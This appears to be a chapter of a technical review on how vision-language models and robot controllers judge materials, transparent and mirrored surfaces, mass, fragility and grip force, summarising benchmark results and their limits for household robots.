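Even when people can touch an object, their expectations affect how heavy it feels. In the size-weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, by up to 50% according to *Examining Whether Semantic Cues Can Affect Felt Heaviness When Lifting Novel Objects*. In the material-weight illusion, two objects differ only in their surface, and the one that looks less dense feels heavier. For example, a block that looks like polystyrene feels heavier than a block of the same size and weight that looks like iron. The usual explanation is that people expect the block that looks like polystyrene to weigh almost nothing,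 so it feels heavy by comparison.

This explanation is in doubt for the size-weight illusion. In *Size Matters*, Buckingham and Goodale (2013) gave people small and large cubes of metal and polystyrene, all of the same mass. Participants expected the metal to be denser, but the illusion did not follow this expectation. In *Object size can influence perceived weight independent of visual estimates*, Plaisier and Smeets (2015) made some objects larger by adding visible holes, so people could see there was no extra material. The larger objects still felt lighter. Learning does play some part, since long practice with small heavy objects and large light ones weakens the illusion and eventually reverses it.

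The material-weight illusion is better evidence than the size-weight illusion that people rely on expectation. *A mass-density model can account for the size-weight illusion* (2018) explains the size effect mostly without expectation, but accepts that expectation may cause the material effect, which it puts at no more than about half as strong. What an object appears to be made of changes how heavy it feels, but contrast with expectation can't be the whole mechanism. In *The material-weight illusion disappears or inverts in objects made of two materials* (2019), people lifted objects that seemed to combine stone, wood or Styrofoam. Although all of them weighed the same, the stone still felt heavier than the wood, and the wood heavier than the Styrofoam, so felt weight shifted towards what people expected instead of away from it.

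### AppCon-Bench

*AppCon-Bench* (November 2026) largely removes a problem with the comparisons so far, which is that an object's identity can hint at its material. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues rendered single objects on a wooden table, using shapes that don't suggest a particular material, such as a sphere, a blob and spheres covered in ridges or bumps. They gave each of 15 base materials three levels of roughness and three of metallicness, then combined the resulting 135 materials with ten shapes and six kinds of lighting.

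In one study, 420 people gave 21,000 answers to 3,000 trials across five tasks, with seven answers per trial. Twelve open-weight VLMs also answered every trial seven times. In the basic task, the participant sees a reference object and two candidates and chooses the candidate made of the same material. Both candidates differ from the reference in lighting or in shape, so the person or model has to recognise the material despite that difference, an ability that vision scientists call constancy.

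| Task | People | Qwen3.8-27B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the reference, two candidates | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| The same, with added visual context | 77.3% | 74.5% |
| Three candidates, with context | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| Say whether two objects share a material | 63.3% | 68.3% |

Qwen3.8-27B was the best model on all three matching tasks. It is two years newer than LLaVA-1.6 (2024), which scored 50% on the basic task, no better than chance. Size mattered less than release date, as Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) has more parameters than Qwen3.8-27B but scored only 61%.

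People and Qwen3.8-27B scored almost the same on the basic task, but the model did better when the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%) and people did better when the shape changed (83.1% against 74.1%). The same pattern appeared in the other two matching tasks, and with three candidates the gap on shape was nearly ten points. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar artificial shapes may explain part of the gap on shape. If so, the model would do better on ordinary mugs and pans, but a household also contains objects with unfamiliar shapes, such as crumpled foil and melted plastic.

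Their finding on context is less secure. They report that models used the extra cues to improve on difficult trials, especially the weaker models. But they defined "difficult" separately for each model, as the fifth of trials on which it did worst without context. A model that guessed at random would have scored below 50% on those trials by chance, so its score would rise towards 50% on the next attempt whatever the images showed. Weak models guess more, so they would show the largest gains. This effect doesn't obviously explain why context helped more with changes of shape than of lighting, so some of the benefit may be real. Over all trials, though, accuracy fell for people and for nine of the 12 models when context was added. Gemma-4-31B (2026) dropped from 76% to 65%.

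Another task showed six candidates, of which up to two matched the reference. People chose exactly the right set in 21% of trials and Qwen3.8-27B in 11%. Most of the models chose too many candidates in 40–50% of trials, compared with 30% for people. Choosing too many is the dangerous mistake for a robot that knows one cup is microwave-safe and looks for others of the same material, because it would wrongly treat each extra cup as safe.

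The same tendency appears when the model compares two objects directly. Qwen3.8-27B was more accurate overall than people, but it answered "same" too often. When the surface properties of a pair really differed and the model reported differences in both gloss and metallicness, it still called the materials the same 39.5% of the time. When people reported both differences for such pairs, they called the materials the same 14% of the time.

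### What a human score is worth

AppCon-Bench tests whether models can match surfaces, so a model could score well without knowing that a surface is metal or that metal sparks in a microwave. The researchers also chose trials for their difficulty and tested no proprietary models. We therefore can't use the 77% to estimate how often models would make mistakes in kitchens, or treat it as a limit on what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

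Matching human accuracy isn't enough to show that a robot is safe, because people make errors too. When only the lighting changed, people still reported a difference in metallicness 44% of the time. Having a person review the robot's photograph isn't a fully independent check either, because the same trials tended to be hard for both people and Qwen3.8-27B, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

Outside an experiment, people rarely have to judge a material from a single image. Liao and colleagues found that people were less confident about images halfway between two materials. In a kitchen, that doubt would prompt someone to turn a cup over, tap it, ask its owner or choose another one. If they can't tell whether a pan is hot, they can leave it for ten minutes. A robot that recognised materials in photographs as well as people do, but acted on its first answer, would have more accidents than they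 do.

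## Why do transparent, reflective and look-alike objects mislead robots?

A camera records what is behind glass or reflected in a mirror, so the pixels may reveal little about the glass or mirror itself. Better algorithms can correct many of the resulting mistakes, but they can't distinguish a plastic cup from a glass one when both produce the same image. The robot then needs a different view or sensor.

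### How the light misleads a camera

The brightness formula in the last section covered only light that a surface reflects. Clear glass reflects a small part of the light and bends most of the rest as it passes through, so the camera records a distorted picture of the background with a few bright highlights. A mirror reflects light from each direction in a single direction, so each point on it shows the camera whatever object that light came from. Polished metal behaves like an imperfect mirror, and a steel kettle shows a squashed picture of the kitchen around it.

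Robots often measure distance with a depth camera. One common type views the scene through two lenses set side by side and measures how far each point shifts between the two pictures:

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses / shift

A stereo camera calculates depth from how far each point shifts between its two images, since nearby points shift more than distant ones. The calculation assumes that both lenses see the same point on the object's surface. This holds well enough for paper and wood, which scatter light in all directions, but not for glass and polished metal.

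*ClearGrasp* (Sajjan, Moore and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of depth error on transparent objects. Highlights often cause missing readings, which leave holes in the depth map. Where light passes through the object, the camera instead gives the distance to the surface behind it. Suppose a drinking glass is 60 cm from the camera and the wall behind it is 90 cm away. If the depth map has a hole where the glass is, the robot can at least detect that the measurement is missing. But a reading of 90 cm looks like any other, so the robot may treat the space as empty and hit the glass with its arm.

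Mirrors cause false readings too. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the camera measures the whole path that light takes by way of the mirror. If the mirror is 1 m away and a cup stands half a metre in front of it, the camera places the cup's reflection 1.5 m away, half a metre behind the mirror. The robot therefore detects open space where there is a sheet of glass.

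### Repairing distances on glass

ClearGrasp uses the highlights that spoil the depth map. Sajjan and Zeng (2020) explain in *Learning to See Transparent Objects* that highlights depend mainly on an object's shape, so a neural network can use them to estimate which way each part of the surface faces. A second network outlines the transparent objects, and a third finds edges where the distance changes suddenly. ClearGrasp then deletes every depth reading inside the outlines and fills the gap from the surrounding surfaces, following the estimated slopes and stopping at the edges. Many of the deleted readings are false, and when Sajjan and colleagues kept them, the root-mean-square error rose from 38 mm to 54 mm.

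With ClearGrasp, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper picked up transparent objects in 72% of 50 attempts, compared with 12% without it. With a suction cup, success rose from 64% to 86%. The system had trouble with clutter, and in bright directional light it mistook the patterns cast through glass for more glass objects.

Newer methods make smaller errors. *MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) had an average error of 6.8 mm on 23,524 images of transparent objects, compared with 12.6 mm for DFNet, a 2022 method released with the same dataset. MIR-Depth starts from a depth estimate based partly on Depth Anything V2, which predicts relative distance from a single colour image. At each pixel, it then searches one wide range of depths to correct errors of tens of centimetres and two narrow ranges to correct errors of millimetres. It uses the depth camera's readings as evidence, but its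 answer doesn't have to match them. The test was easier than a home would be in one respect, because the researchers supplied the outline of each transparent object, which a robot wouldn't have for a glass door it hadn't noticed.

*UA-Depth* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) works without the outline and also maps how uncertain each distance is. In a zero-shot test on the same dataset, 89% of its distances on objects were within 5% of the truth. On another dataset, which it was trained on, the share was 96% with unfamiliar backgrounds but only 67% when a translucent bin partly covered the objects. The uncertainty map tends to pick out the pixels with the largest errors, where a robot should avoid placing its fingers. The map's scores measure how well it ranks pixels by error, not whether its values match the size of the errors, so a robot couldn't read it as an error in millimetres.

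False readings are still a problem for this method. On a synthetic set of transparent objects, guiding the repair with the uncertainty map lowered the share of distances within 5% of the true value from 72% to 67%. Cao and colleagues traced 77.5% of the added error to places where the depth camera had given a false distance.

### Telling glass from plastic with radar

An accurate depth map shows where a cup is but not what it is made of. *VLMaterial* (Zhu and Chen, April 2026) tested VLMs on 41 everyday objects. The objects were cups, bottles, kettles, boxes, plates and flat boards, each in metal, frosted glass, mirror glass, ceramic, plastic, wood and paper, except for a paper kettle.

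In a laboratory test, three VLMs from 2025 identified the type of every object correctly, but not every material. Gemini 3 Pro got the material right for 31 of 41 objects (75.61%), GPT-5 for 30 (73.17%) and Qwen3-VL for 28 (68.29%), though the test is too small to rank the models. In the camera-only tests, the VLM misidentified a metal plate and a plastic plate as ceramic, and a robot relying on either answer might put the plate in a microwave. When Zhu and Chen repeated the question 100 times for each object, the VLM identified one transparent plastic cup as glass every time, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake.

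They then added a small radar that sends out radio waves with a wavelength of 5 mm. How strongly a material reflects these waves depends on its dielectric constant, a measure of its response to an electric field. Glass and plastic have different dielectric constants even when they look the same.

The strength of the echo also depends on the object's distance and size, so the system has to remove those effects. It corrects for distance by comparing the echo with that of a metal ball of known size, and for size by dividing by the area of the patch that reflects most strongly. Comparison with a smooth metal plate then gives the reflection coefficient r, the fraction of the wave's amplitude that the surface sends back. For a wave that strikes the surface head-on:

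dielectric constant = ((1 + r) / (1 − r))²

An r of 0.25 gives a constant of about 2.8, close to the 2.87 that the radar measured for a plastic cup. An r of 0.5 gives 9, within the measured range of 8.2 to 10.0 for glass. In theory, metal reflects everything, so its constant is infinite, but one metal object measured 30.51, and Gemini misidentified it as ceramic. Zhu and Chen solved this by giving Gemini the radar's readings for the seven flat boards, one of each material, as references.

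The camera and the radar each propose a set of possible materials. If the sets overlap, the system chooses the material they share. For a plastic cup, the camera might propose glass or plastic and the radar plastic, which settles the matter. If the sets don't overlap, the system weights each sensor according to its uncertainty, U:

camera's weight = e^(−U of camera) / (e^(−U of camera) + e^(−U of radar))

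The system divides the weight between the camera and the radar, then multiplies the probability of each sensor's answer by its weight. The camera's uncertainty rises with dim light, clutter and low confidence from the vision-language model, while the radar's rises with a weak echo, a long distance and a slanted surface. In one case the radar misclassified a smooth wooden box as metal, but the system scored the camera's answer at 88% and the radar's at 12%, and correctly chose wood.

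The method is less exact than its formula suggests, because Zhu and Chen don't assign numerical weights to the factors. They describe the rules in the prompt, and Gemini estimates how reliable each sensor is. The structure still helps. When they gave Gemini the picture, the radar readings and the physical rules in a single prompt and left the decision to it, it made many mistakes whenever the sensors disagreed.

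They also tested four counterfeits: an aluminium and plastic panel that looks like ceramic, a ceramic board that looks like wood, and two plastic objects, one that looks like wood and one that looks like ceramic.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Counterfeits identified |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only (Gemini 3 Pro) | 78.74% | 0 of 4 |
| Radar only | 41.73% | 3 of 4 |
| Camera and radar | 96.08% | 4 of 4 |

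The overall percentages appear to cover different trials. The 96.08% equals 98 out of 102, which fits 34 objects in three rooms, without the boards. The other two percentages equal 100 and 53 out of 127, which fits all 41 objects in three rooms plus the counterfeits. The combined system made only four mistakes, so it would score 96.9% on the larger set, and the advantage of using both sensors remains.

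Three of the four mistakes involved the same paper bottle. In the fourth, the system called a plastic plate ceramic, which is more dangerous when using a microwave than mistaking ceramic for plastic.

The main test's conditions also favoured the radar. Each object was alone, about 25 cm away, with a fairly smooth side facing the sensor. For one cup that side was the flat base, which is hidden when the cup stands on a table. None of the counterfeits was a cup with thin metal trim, such as a gold band. The radar measures the patch that reflects most strongly, so it might identify the ceramic correctly and miss the trim.

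### Mirrors and collision judgements

MIRA-Bench, which Yin and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 14,140 questions about space rather than material. They are based on 1,011 colour and depth images from 525 scenes with mirrors, windows, screens or water. In the main test, the researchers marked the reflecting surfaces on the images so that models didn't have to find them first. People who saw the depth maps answered 90.7% of the questions correctly. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026), scored 40.1%, and GPT-5.4 (2026) scored 32.3%. Random guessing would score 14.1%.

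Some questions are about whether moving the camera in a given direction would risk a collision, taking into account things visible only in the mirror. People got 91.5% of these right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), got 61.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 60.0%. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "not sure", so random guessing would score 33%. But if "not sure" is rarely correct, a model could get about half right by guessing between "yes" and "no", and the best models scored only about ten points higher than that.

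Depth maps made these judgements worse for Qwen3.5-9B (2026), a small open model. It answered 52.6% of the collision questions correctly from the colour image alone and 36.0% with the depth map added. The percentages are consistent with about 175 questions, which would mean about 29 fewer correct answers, too many to put down to chance. On 10,000 spatial questions about scenes without reflections, adding depth changed the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an extra image doesn't confuse it in general. More likely, it relied on distances that the mirror had made wrong. The detailed comparison covers only this model, so it doesn't show that depth maps harm collision judgements by stronger ones.

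### Robots in front of mirrors

The models in *When Depth Lies* only answer questions. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests in November, mostly in simulation. Five robot controllers attempted eight tasks under four conditions: no mirror, one upright mirror, two upright mirrors at right angles, and a mirrored tabletop. WALL-OSS is a VLA, VPP2 is a controller that also predicts what will happen next, and GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that controls the robot by calling motion tools. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each controller completed the task.

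| Controller (2026) | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

GPT-6 Astra lost the least, though it had only 40 episodes per condition, where the others had 120.

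An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests for WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with plain panels of the same shape. The panel itself appears to have caused many of the failures. WALL-OSS succeeded in 67.5% of episodes with nothing added, about 26% with one plain panel and 22% with one mirror, so the reflection accounts for only about 4 of the 46 points lost. The effect of reflections was much clearer with two panels, where WALL-OSS succeeded in about 34% of episodes with plain panels and 15% with mirrors, and Awomo-0.5 in 39% with plain panels and 7% with mirrors. Collisions can't explain the whole difference, because in at least half of the cases where a controller failed only with the mirror, the robot had touched neither the mirror nor the plain panel.

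The mirrored tabletop changes only the surface and adds no obstacle. On three grasping tasks, VPP2 closed its gripper on nothing and raised it empty in 96% of episodes with the mirrored tabletop, and in none with the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues did not control for the mirrored tabletop's unfamiliar appearance, so some of the drop in performance may have little to do with reflections.

A real robot arm also did worse with mirrors. Controlled by the vision-language-action model π0.5 (2025), it completed 77.5% of its trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. With FastWAM (2026), the rates were 60%, 30% and 10%. Each rate comes from 40 trials over four tasks. On block stacking, the success rate with both controllers fell from 80% on the ordinary tabletop to zero on the mirrored one.

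These success rates understate the hazard because touching a mirror didn't count as a failure. With two mirrors, GPT-6 Astra completed 52.5% of the simulated tasks but touched a mirror in 85% of episodes. In a home, some of those contacts might break the glass.

### When two objects give the same image

People did well on MIRA-Bench, so most of its images must contain enough information to answer the questions. A better model could avoid most of those mistakes with the same camera. This may not be true of look-alike cups. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a cup is plastic once the robot has seen it:

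odds after = odds before × P(image | plastic) / P(image | glass)

If plastic and glass are equally likely to produce the image, the fraction is 1 and the image doesn't change the odds. As with the refilled energy drink bottle, even the best algorithm can then rely only on how common each kind is.

It isn't clear how many of Gemini 3 Pro's ten mistakes in the laboratory were of this kind. Zhu and Chen tried phone photographs of up to 48 megapixels, but the VLM still mistook a plastic box for glass and a plastic plate for ceramic, which suggests sharper pictures aren't enough. But a person might have noticed a seam or a scratch that the model missed, and Zhu and Chen give no human scores for comparison.

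When a robot misjudges where an object is, the result is mostly collisions and breakage, and better algorithms can often correct the error. Misjudging what an object is made of or contains can lead to fires, burns and poisoning, and correcting that error more often requires another source of evidence.

| Mistake | What could correct it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the wall behind a drinking glass | A better algorithm, if it detects the glass | Breakage, spills, cuts |
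| Taking a reflection for a real object or open space | A better algorithm, if the mirror's edge is in view | Collision, broken glass |
| Taking polished metal for ceramic | A better algorithm in some cases, radar in others | Sparks in a microwave |
| Taking plastic for identical-looking glass | Radar or touch | Melted plastic, contaminated food |
| Taking torch fuel for identical-looking apple juice | A reliable label or a chemical sensor | Poisoning, fire |

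When a mirror fills the whole view, no algorithm can rule out a collision from that one image. Yin and colleagues left such images out of MIRA-Bench because even people can't tell them from real scenes. Moving sideways isn't enough to reveal a perfect flat mirror, since the reflected room shifts just as a real room beyond a doorway would. The robot has to bring its own reflection or the mirror's edge into view, or use another sensor, such as a thermal camera, which can distinguish some reflections from real objects.

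## Can a robot estimate mass, fragility, stability and softness before it lifts?

After finding a cup and guessing what it is made of, a robot has to choose a starting grip force before touching it. The grip must be strong enough to hold the cup without crushing it. Vision-language models now estimate the mass of small household objects fairly well, with a typical error of about a quarter. But they can't see inside opaque containers, and researchers have hardly tested whether they can judge how much force an object will bear or how easily it will tip over.

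### Density times volume

A photograph doesn't show weight directly, so a robot has to infer it:

mass = density × volume

A robot can estimate an object's mass by multiplying its volume, which comes from its size and shape, by the density of its material. This is unreliable because most household objects are hollow, and many have something inside. A steel bottle 7 cm across and 20 cm tall would weigh about 6 kg if it were solid. With walls half a millimetre thick, it weighs about 0.2 kg empty and nearly 1 kg full of water. A robot that identified the steel and measured the outside perfectly could still overestimate the empty bottle's mass by a factor of 30 if it assumed the bottle was solid.

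In *image2mass*, Standley, Sener and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on about 150,000 Amazon products with listed weights. The network receives each object's length, width and height along with its photograph, because a toy car can look just like a real one in a photograph. One part of the network estimates the object's thickness at each pixel. Two others estimate a density and a volume, which the network multiplies to estimate the mass.

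To score the estimates, they preferred a ratio that treats guesses that are too high and too low alike:

ratio score = the smaller of (estimate / true mass) and (true mass / estimate)

An estimate scores 1 if it is exact and 0.5 if it is half or double the true mass. On 56 household objects, the network averaged 0.68, and 77% of its estimates were within a factor of two. The median person among four who had practised the task did about as well, with 0.68 and 80%. Taking the median of the four people's guesses for each object raised the score to 0.75, so the pictures and dimensions contained more information than the network used.

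Its worst mistakes involved both density and volume. It mistook a white ceramic dish for plastic, overestimated the thickness of a thin metal cup, and failed to account for the lead in a car battery. Standley and colleagues also point out that a full milk carton looks the same as an empty one.

### Building the object in three dimensions

Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Property Understanding from Language-Embedded Feature Fields*, replaced most of the training with a language model's general knowledge. Their system, NeRF2Physics, first builds a 3D model of the object from about 30 photographs. GPT-3.5 reads a caption of one photograph and lists five materials that the object might contain, with a density and a likely thickness for each. CLIP then compares small patches of the surface with the names of the materials, and the system adds up the patches:

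mass ≈ Σ density × thickness × area of patch

The method uses thickness to account for hollow objects. When Zhai and colleagues removed it and treated the objects as solid, the average mass error nearly doubled, from 9.8 kg to 18.6 kg. These errors are large because the test objects, from a set of Amazon products called ABO, are mostly furniture.

The method depends on the caption and how the surface looks. It failed on a wooden box because the captioning model labeled it a brick, so GPT-3.5 proposed sand and concrete as materials. It also classified a black-painted plastic cart as steel.

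Later systems are faster or need fewer pictures, but hardly more accurate. In *Efficient Structure-Guided 3D Physical Property Reasoning* (CVPR workshop, 2026), Lan, An and colleagues noticed that NeRF2Physics spends much of its time running CLIP on thousands of overlapping patches. Their method divides the object into parts, such as a table's top and legs, then samples ten points from each part and keeps only the three best views of each point. In a sample of five scenes, this cut the number of patches from 28,040 to 702. The time per object fell from 66 seconds to 3.8.

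A robot would wait longer than 3.8 seconds, because that figure leaves out the 3D reconstruction and a call to GPT-4o that typically takes 3 to 7 seconds. Lan and colleagues run the call in parallel with the other steps, but the step that divides the object into parts can't finish without a number from GPT-4o's answer. Based on their timings, the whole estimate probably takes four to eight seconds once the 3D model exists.

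Lan and colleagues' system has two weaknesses that matter for judging hazards. Its overlap score for glass was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it essentially never marked glass in the right place. The second weakness, which they acknowledge, is that paint, veneer and upholstery hide whatever is underneath.

*SiPhy* (Le, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) estimates mass from a single photograph and an estimate of depth. The material the system predicted correlated only weakly with an object's mass, so the researchers concentrated on thickness. GPT-4 revises the thickness according to whether the first estimate suggests a heavy or a light object. This raised the ratio score for heavy objects from 0.57 to 0.65 but lowered it for light ones from 0.58 to 0.54, so the revision would do more harm than good for a robot arm that mostly handles light objects.

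| System | Test objects | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|
| image2mass (2017) | 56 household objects | 0.68 |
| image2mass, as run by Zhai and colleagues | 100 from ABO | 0.34 |
| NeRF2Physics (2024) | 100 from ABO | 0.55 |
| Lan and colleagues (2026) | 500 from ABO | 0.57 |
| SiPhy (2026) | 100 from ABO | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), with a size scale | About 300 small objects | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), with the object outlined | About 300 small objects | 0.81 |

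Small differences in this table mean little. Another system, PUGS, scored 0.58 when Lan and colleagues ran it on all 500 ABO objects and 0.30 when Le and colleagues ran it on 100 of them. That gap is much larger than any between the scores of the three newest systems tested on ABO.

### Asking a vision-language model for the mass

The last two rows of the table come from *PhysQuantAgent* by Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026). They weighed about 300 objects that a robot arm could pick up and filmed each from all sides. The median object weighs 80 g, compared with 12.7 kg for ABO. They then asked a VLM for each object's weight, without building a 3D model.

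Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.72 from the plain images and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78. Yokomizo and colleagues also tested the models with one of three aids: a box around the object, its measured width and height, or a picture of what it might look like cut open. Every aid helped a little. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most with the measurements, to 0.75, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved most with the box, to 0.81.

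An image generator invents the cut-open picture, so it can show the VLM that mugs are hollow but not whether this mug has coffee in it. Some of the pictures contained objects that didn't exist, which led the VLM to overestimate the mass.

The VLMs also beat NeRF2Physics on these objects. The comparison may understate NeRF2Physics's accuracy, because the method multiplies its estimates by a correction factor that Zhai and colleagues fitted to ABO's furniture. In *PhysGraph* (2026), however, a new 3D method estimated the masses of 25 simulated objects, from small appliances to furniture, better than GPT-5 did. Asking a VLM may therefore work best for small, familiar objects whose usual weights it learned in training.

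A score of 0.81 means that a typical estimate is about a fifth too low or a quarter too high. But the score is an average, so it can hide a very large error. If a model scored 0.85 on 19 objects and then mistook a full 350 g cup for an empty 10 g one, its average over the 20 would still be 0.81.

### Full and empty containers

For a container, a robot has to add the contents:

mass = empty container + fill level × capacity × density of contents

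In *Towards safe human-to-robot handovers of unknown containers*, Pang, Xompero and colleagues (2021) used this formula for a robot that takes a cup from a person's hand. A neural network classified the contents as pasta, rice or water, and the cup as empty, half full or full, from two camera views. It could also output "unknown", which they added for opaque and translucent cups. They ran the handovers in simulation, partly because a real robot acting on a bad estimate might hurt the person.

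The researchers weighed the empty containers and gave their system the results, so it had to estimate only the mass of the contents. A home robot wouldn't have those measurements.

A robot can see the fill level in a clear container, but a false depth reading makes its estimate of the container's capacity wrong. It calculates an object's width by multiplying the width in pixels by the distance, so the drinking glass in the last section, 60 cm away but measured at 90 cm, seems one and a half times as wide as it is. If the other dimensions grow in proportion, the estimated volume is 3.4 times the true volume. Yokomizo and colleagues saw errors of this kind when the laser in their depth sensor passed through glass.

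### How hard to grip a cup

Suppose a gripper holds a cup between two fingers, each pressing inwards with force N. Friction at each finger can support at most μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and cup. Together the fingers can support 2μN. They have to support the cup's weight, mg, plus the force needed to accelerate it upwards, ma:

2μN ≥ m(g + a), so N ≥ m(g + a) / (2μ)

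For a cup held still, a is zero. If μ is 0.5, the condition becomes N ≥ mg. An empty 10 g cup needs about 0.1 newtons from each finger. With 340 ml of water in it, the cup weighs 350 g and needs 3.4 newtons. Lifting the full cup with an acceleration of 2 m/s² takes 4.1 newtons. If the full cup is wet and μ drops to 0.25, holding it still takes 6.9 newtons.

Grip force also has an upper limit, at which the wall buckles. A safe grip lies between the two limits, but a robot doesn't know the lower one unless it knows the fill level.

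| Force per finger | If the cup is empty | If the cup is full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N | Just holds it | Drops it |
| 1.8 N, for a mass halfway between | May crush it | Drops it |
| 3.4 N | More likely to crush it | Just holds it, with no margin |

The middle row, which averages the two possible masses, is the worst choice. It gives the smallest expected error, but the grip is too weak for the full cup and 18 times stronger than the empty one needs. The 3.4 N setting would be acceptable for a sturdy mug, whose wall can take far more, so the fill level matters most for thin paper and plastic cups. If the wall buckles below 3.4 N, these fingers can't hold the full cup safely, and the robot has to support it from underneath or use fingers with more friction.

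*DeliGrasp* (Xie, Valentini and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with real paper cups. A gripper that closed until it measured 2 N succeeded in five of ten trials with an empty cup and four of ten with a water-filled one. At 10 N, it failed every trial with both. A robot can calculate the mass from the forces on its arms after lift-off, as in *Dual-Arm Box Manipulation via Online Inertial Estimation and Convex Wrench Optimization* (2026), but by then it has already chosen its first grip.

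### Letting a language model set the force

DeliGrasp handled both cups correctly in all 20 trials. It gives GPT-4 a short description of the object and asks for its mass, coefficient of friction and spring constant, which is the force needed to compress the object by a given distance. It then computes a target force of mg/μ, the total for both fingers, which equals 2N in the condition above. The gripper closes in small steps until it measures that force.

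For "empty paper cup", GPT-4 estimated a mass of 10 g and a friction coefficient of 0.4, which gives a target grip force of 0.25 N. For "paper cup filled with water", it estimated 250 g and 0.6, which gives about 4.1 N. The true masses were 3.6 g and 106 g. Both mass estimates were too high, but they were useful because they were roughly right about how many times heavier the water made the cup. However, a person had told GPT-4 which cup was full, so the trials don't show whether a robot could have seen the difference.

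DeliGrasp lifted delicate objects undamaged in 80% of 120 trials, which used 12 objects including a raspberry, a taco shell and a paper aeroplane. Closing the gripper at full force succeeded in 28%. An older method, which starts with a light grip and tightens it when the object slips, succeeded in 55% at best.

DeliGrasp did this with poor estimates. GPT-4 overestimated mass by a factor of 2.5 on average, and its spring constants were off by a factor of 6.5. These errors did less damage than their size suggests because the spring constant affects only how quickly the gripper tightens, and the gripper still uses the force sensor's reading to stop. GPT-4 also tended to overestimate friction, which partly cancelled its errors in mass. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 give the force directly, without estimating the properties first, success fell to 70%.

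Some objects were harder to estimate because they were in an unusual state. GPT-4 estimated that a 92 g wet sponge weighed 20 g, roughly what a dry one might weigh, and the gripper dropped it in all ten trials. With GPT-3.5, a smaller model, the gripper succeeded in nine of ten trials after the researchers fine-tuned the model on comparisons between objects and prompted it to compare the sponge with lighter and heavier things.

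Friction also depends on the gripper. *Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used soft, flexible fingers with a friction coefficient above 1 for most objects. Newer VLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, assumed much less friction, so they overestimated the force needed when given only a photograph and a description of the gripper. For an opened cracker box, the estimate was 2.75 times too high, and the gripper crushed the box.

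Shang and colleagues fixed much of this by showing the VLM a few similar objects together with the smallest force that had lifted each one. In tests on 129 objects, the average error fell by 72%, to 0.43 N at best. On 30 new objects, the robot chose a suitable force 87% of the time, up from 63%. The error is still about twice the 0.2 N that both fingers together need to lift the empty 10 g cup, so the lightest objects remain the easiest to crush.

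### Softness is not fragility

Softness is how far an object gives when pressed, and fragility is how little force or bending will damage it. An egg is stiff and fragile, a sponge is soft but difficult to damage, and a raspberry is both soft and fragile. A robot that judges fragility by softness will grip a wet sponge too lightly and drop it, and will grip an egg too hard and break it.

Visible signs of softness include sagging, creases and the type of material. Zhai and colleagues measured the hardness of 31 spots on 11 objects and tested whether NeRF2Physics could tell which of two spots was harder. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4V (2023) and 50% for guessing.

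A robot can't set its grip from a material's hardness alone, because an object's softness also depends on its shape. Aluminium is stiff, but an empty drinks can buckles in one hand. A flat sheet's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness, so halving the thickness makes it eight times easier to bend but only halves its weight. An error in thickness therefore affects an estimate of softness far more than an estimate of mass. Softness can also depend on an object's state, since opening a cracker box weakens it without changing the cardboard.

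SiPhy estimates Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, with an average error of 52 gigapascals on synthetic objects. Steel's modulus is about 200 gigapascals and wood's about 10, so an estimate with that much error would be tolerable for steel but useless for telling wood from rubber.

An object's breaking point is even harder to see, and the most convincing results come from studies that squeezed the objects first. *V2F* (2026) measured how date fruits of different varieties and moisture levels respond to pressure, then trained a system to predict a safe grip from an image and a few facts about the fruit. Its predictions explained about 70% of the variation for varieties and moisture levels not used in training. A robot using these predictions left dents of less than a millimetre. Such measurements are practical in a packing plant that handles one kind of fruit, but less so in a home,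 which contains thousands of kinds of object.

Choosing a good force also doesn't guarantee that a robot hand will apply it well. In *VisForce*, Lee and Lim (2026) drew the current and desired force at each fingertip onto a VLA's camera images. The hand lifted an egg in 70% of trials and a tube of toothpaste in 80%.

### Damage in a collision

A robot can also break things by bumping into them, and it may sometimes have to choose which of two objects to hit. *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models* (Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2026) tested whether VLMs could make that judgement. The researchers generated 100 realistic pictures of something about to hit a robot, such as a balloon, a plant, a splash of water or a wrench. Four VLMs, including GPT-5.2, rated the risk of damage to the robot and to the object from 0 to 10.

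All four models gave sharp and bulky objects the highest scores for damage to the robot, and soft objects, mushrooms and plants the lowest. For damage to the object, they gave high scores to animals, plants and mushrooms. Only GLM-4.6V (2025) gave low object-damage scores to sturdy, bulky objects such as wrenches and stones. Kiemel and colleagues considered those scores reasonable, which suggests that the other three models overestimated the damage.

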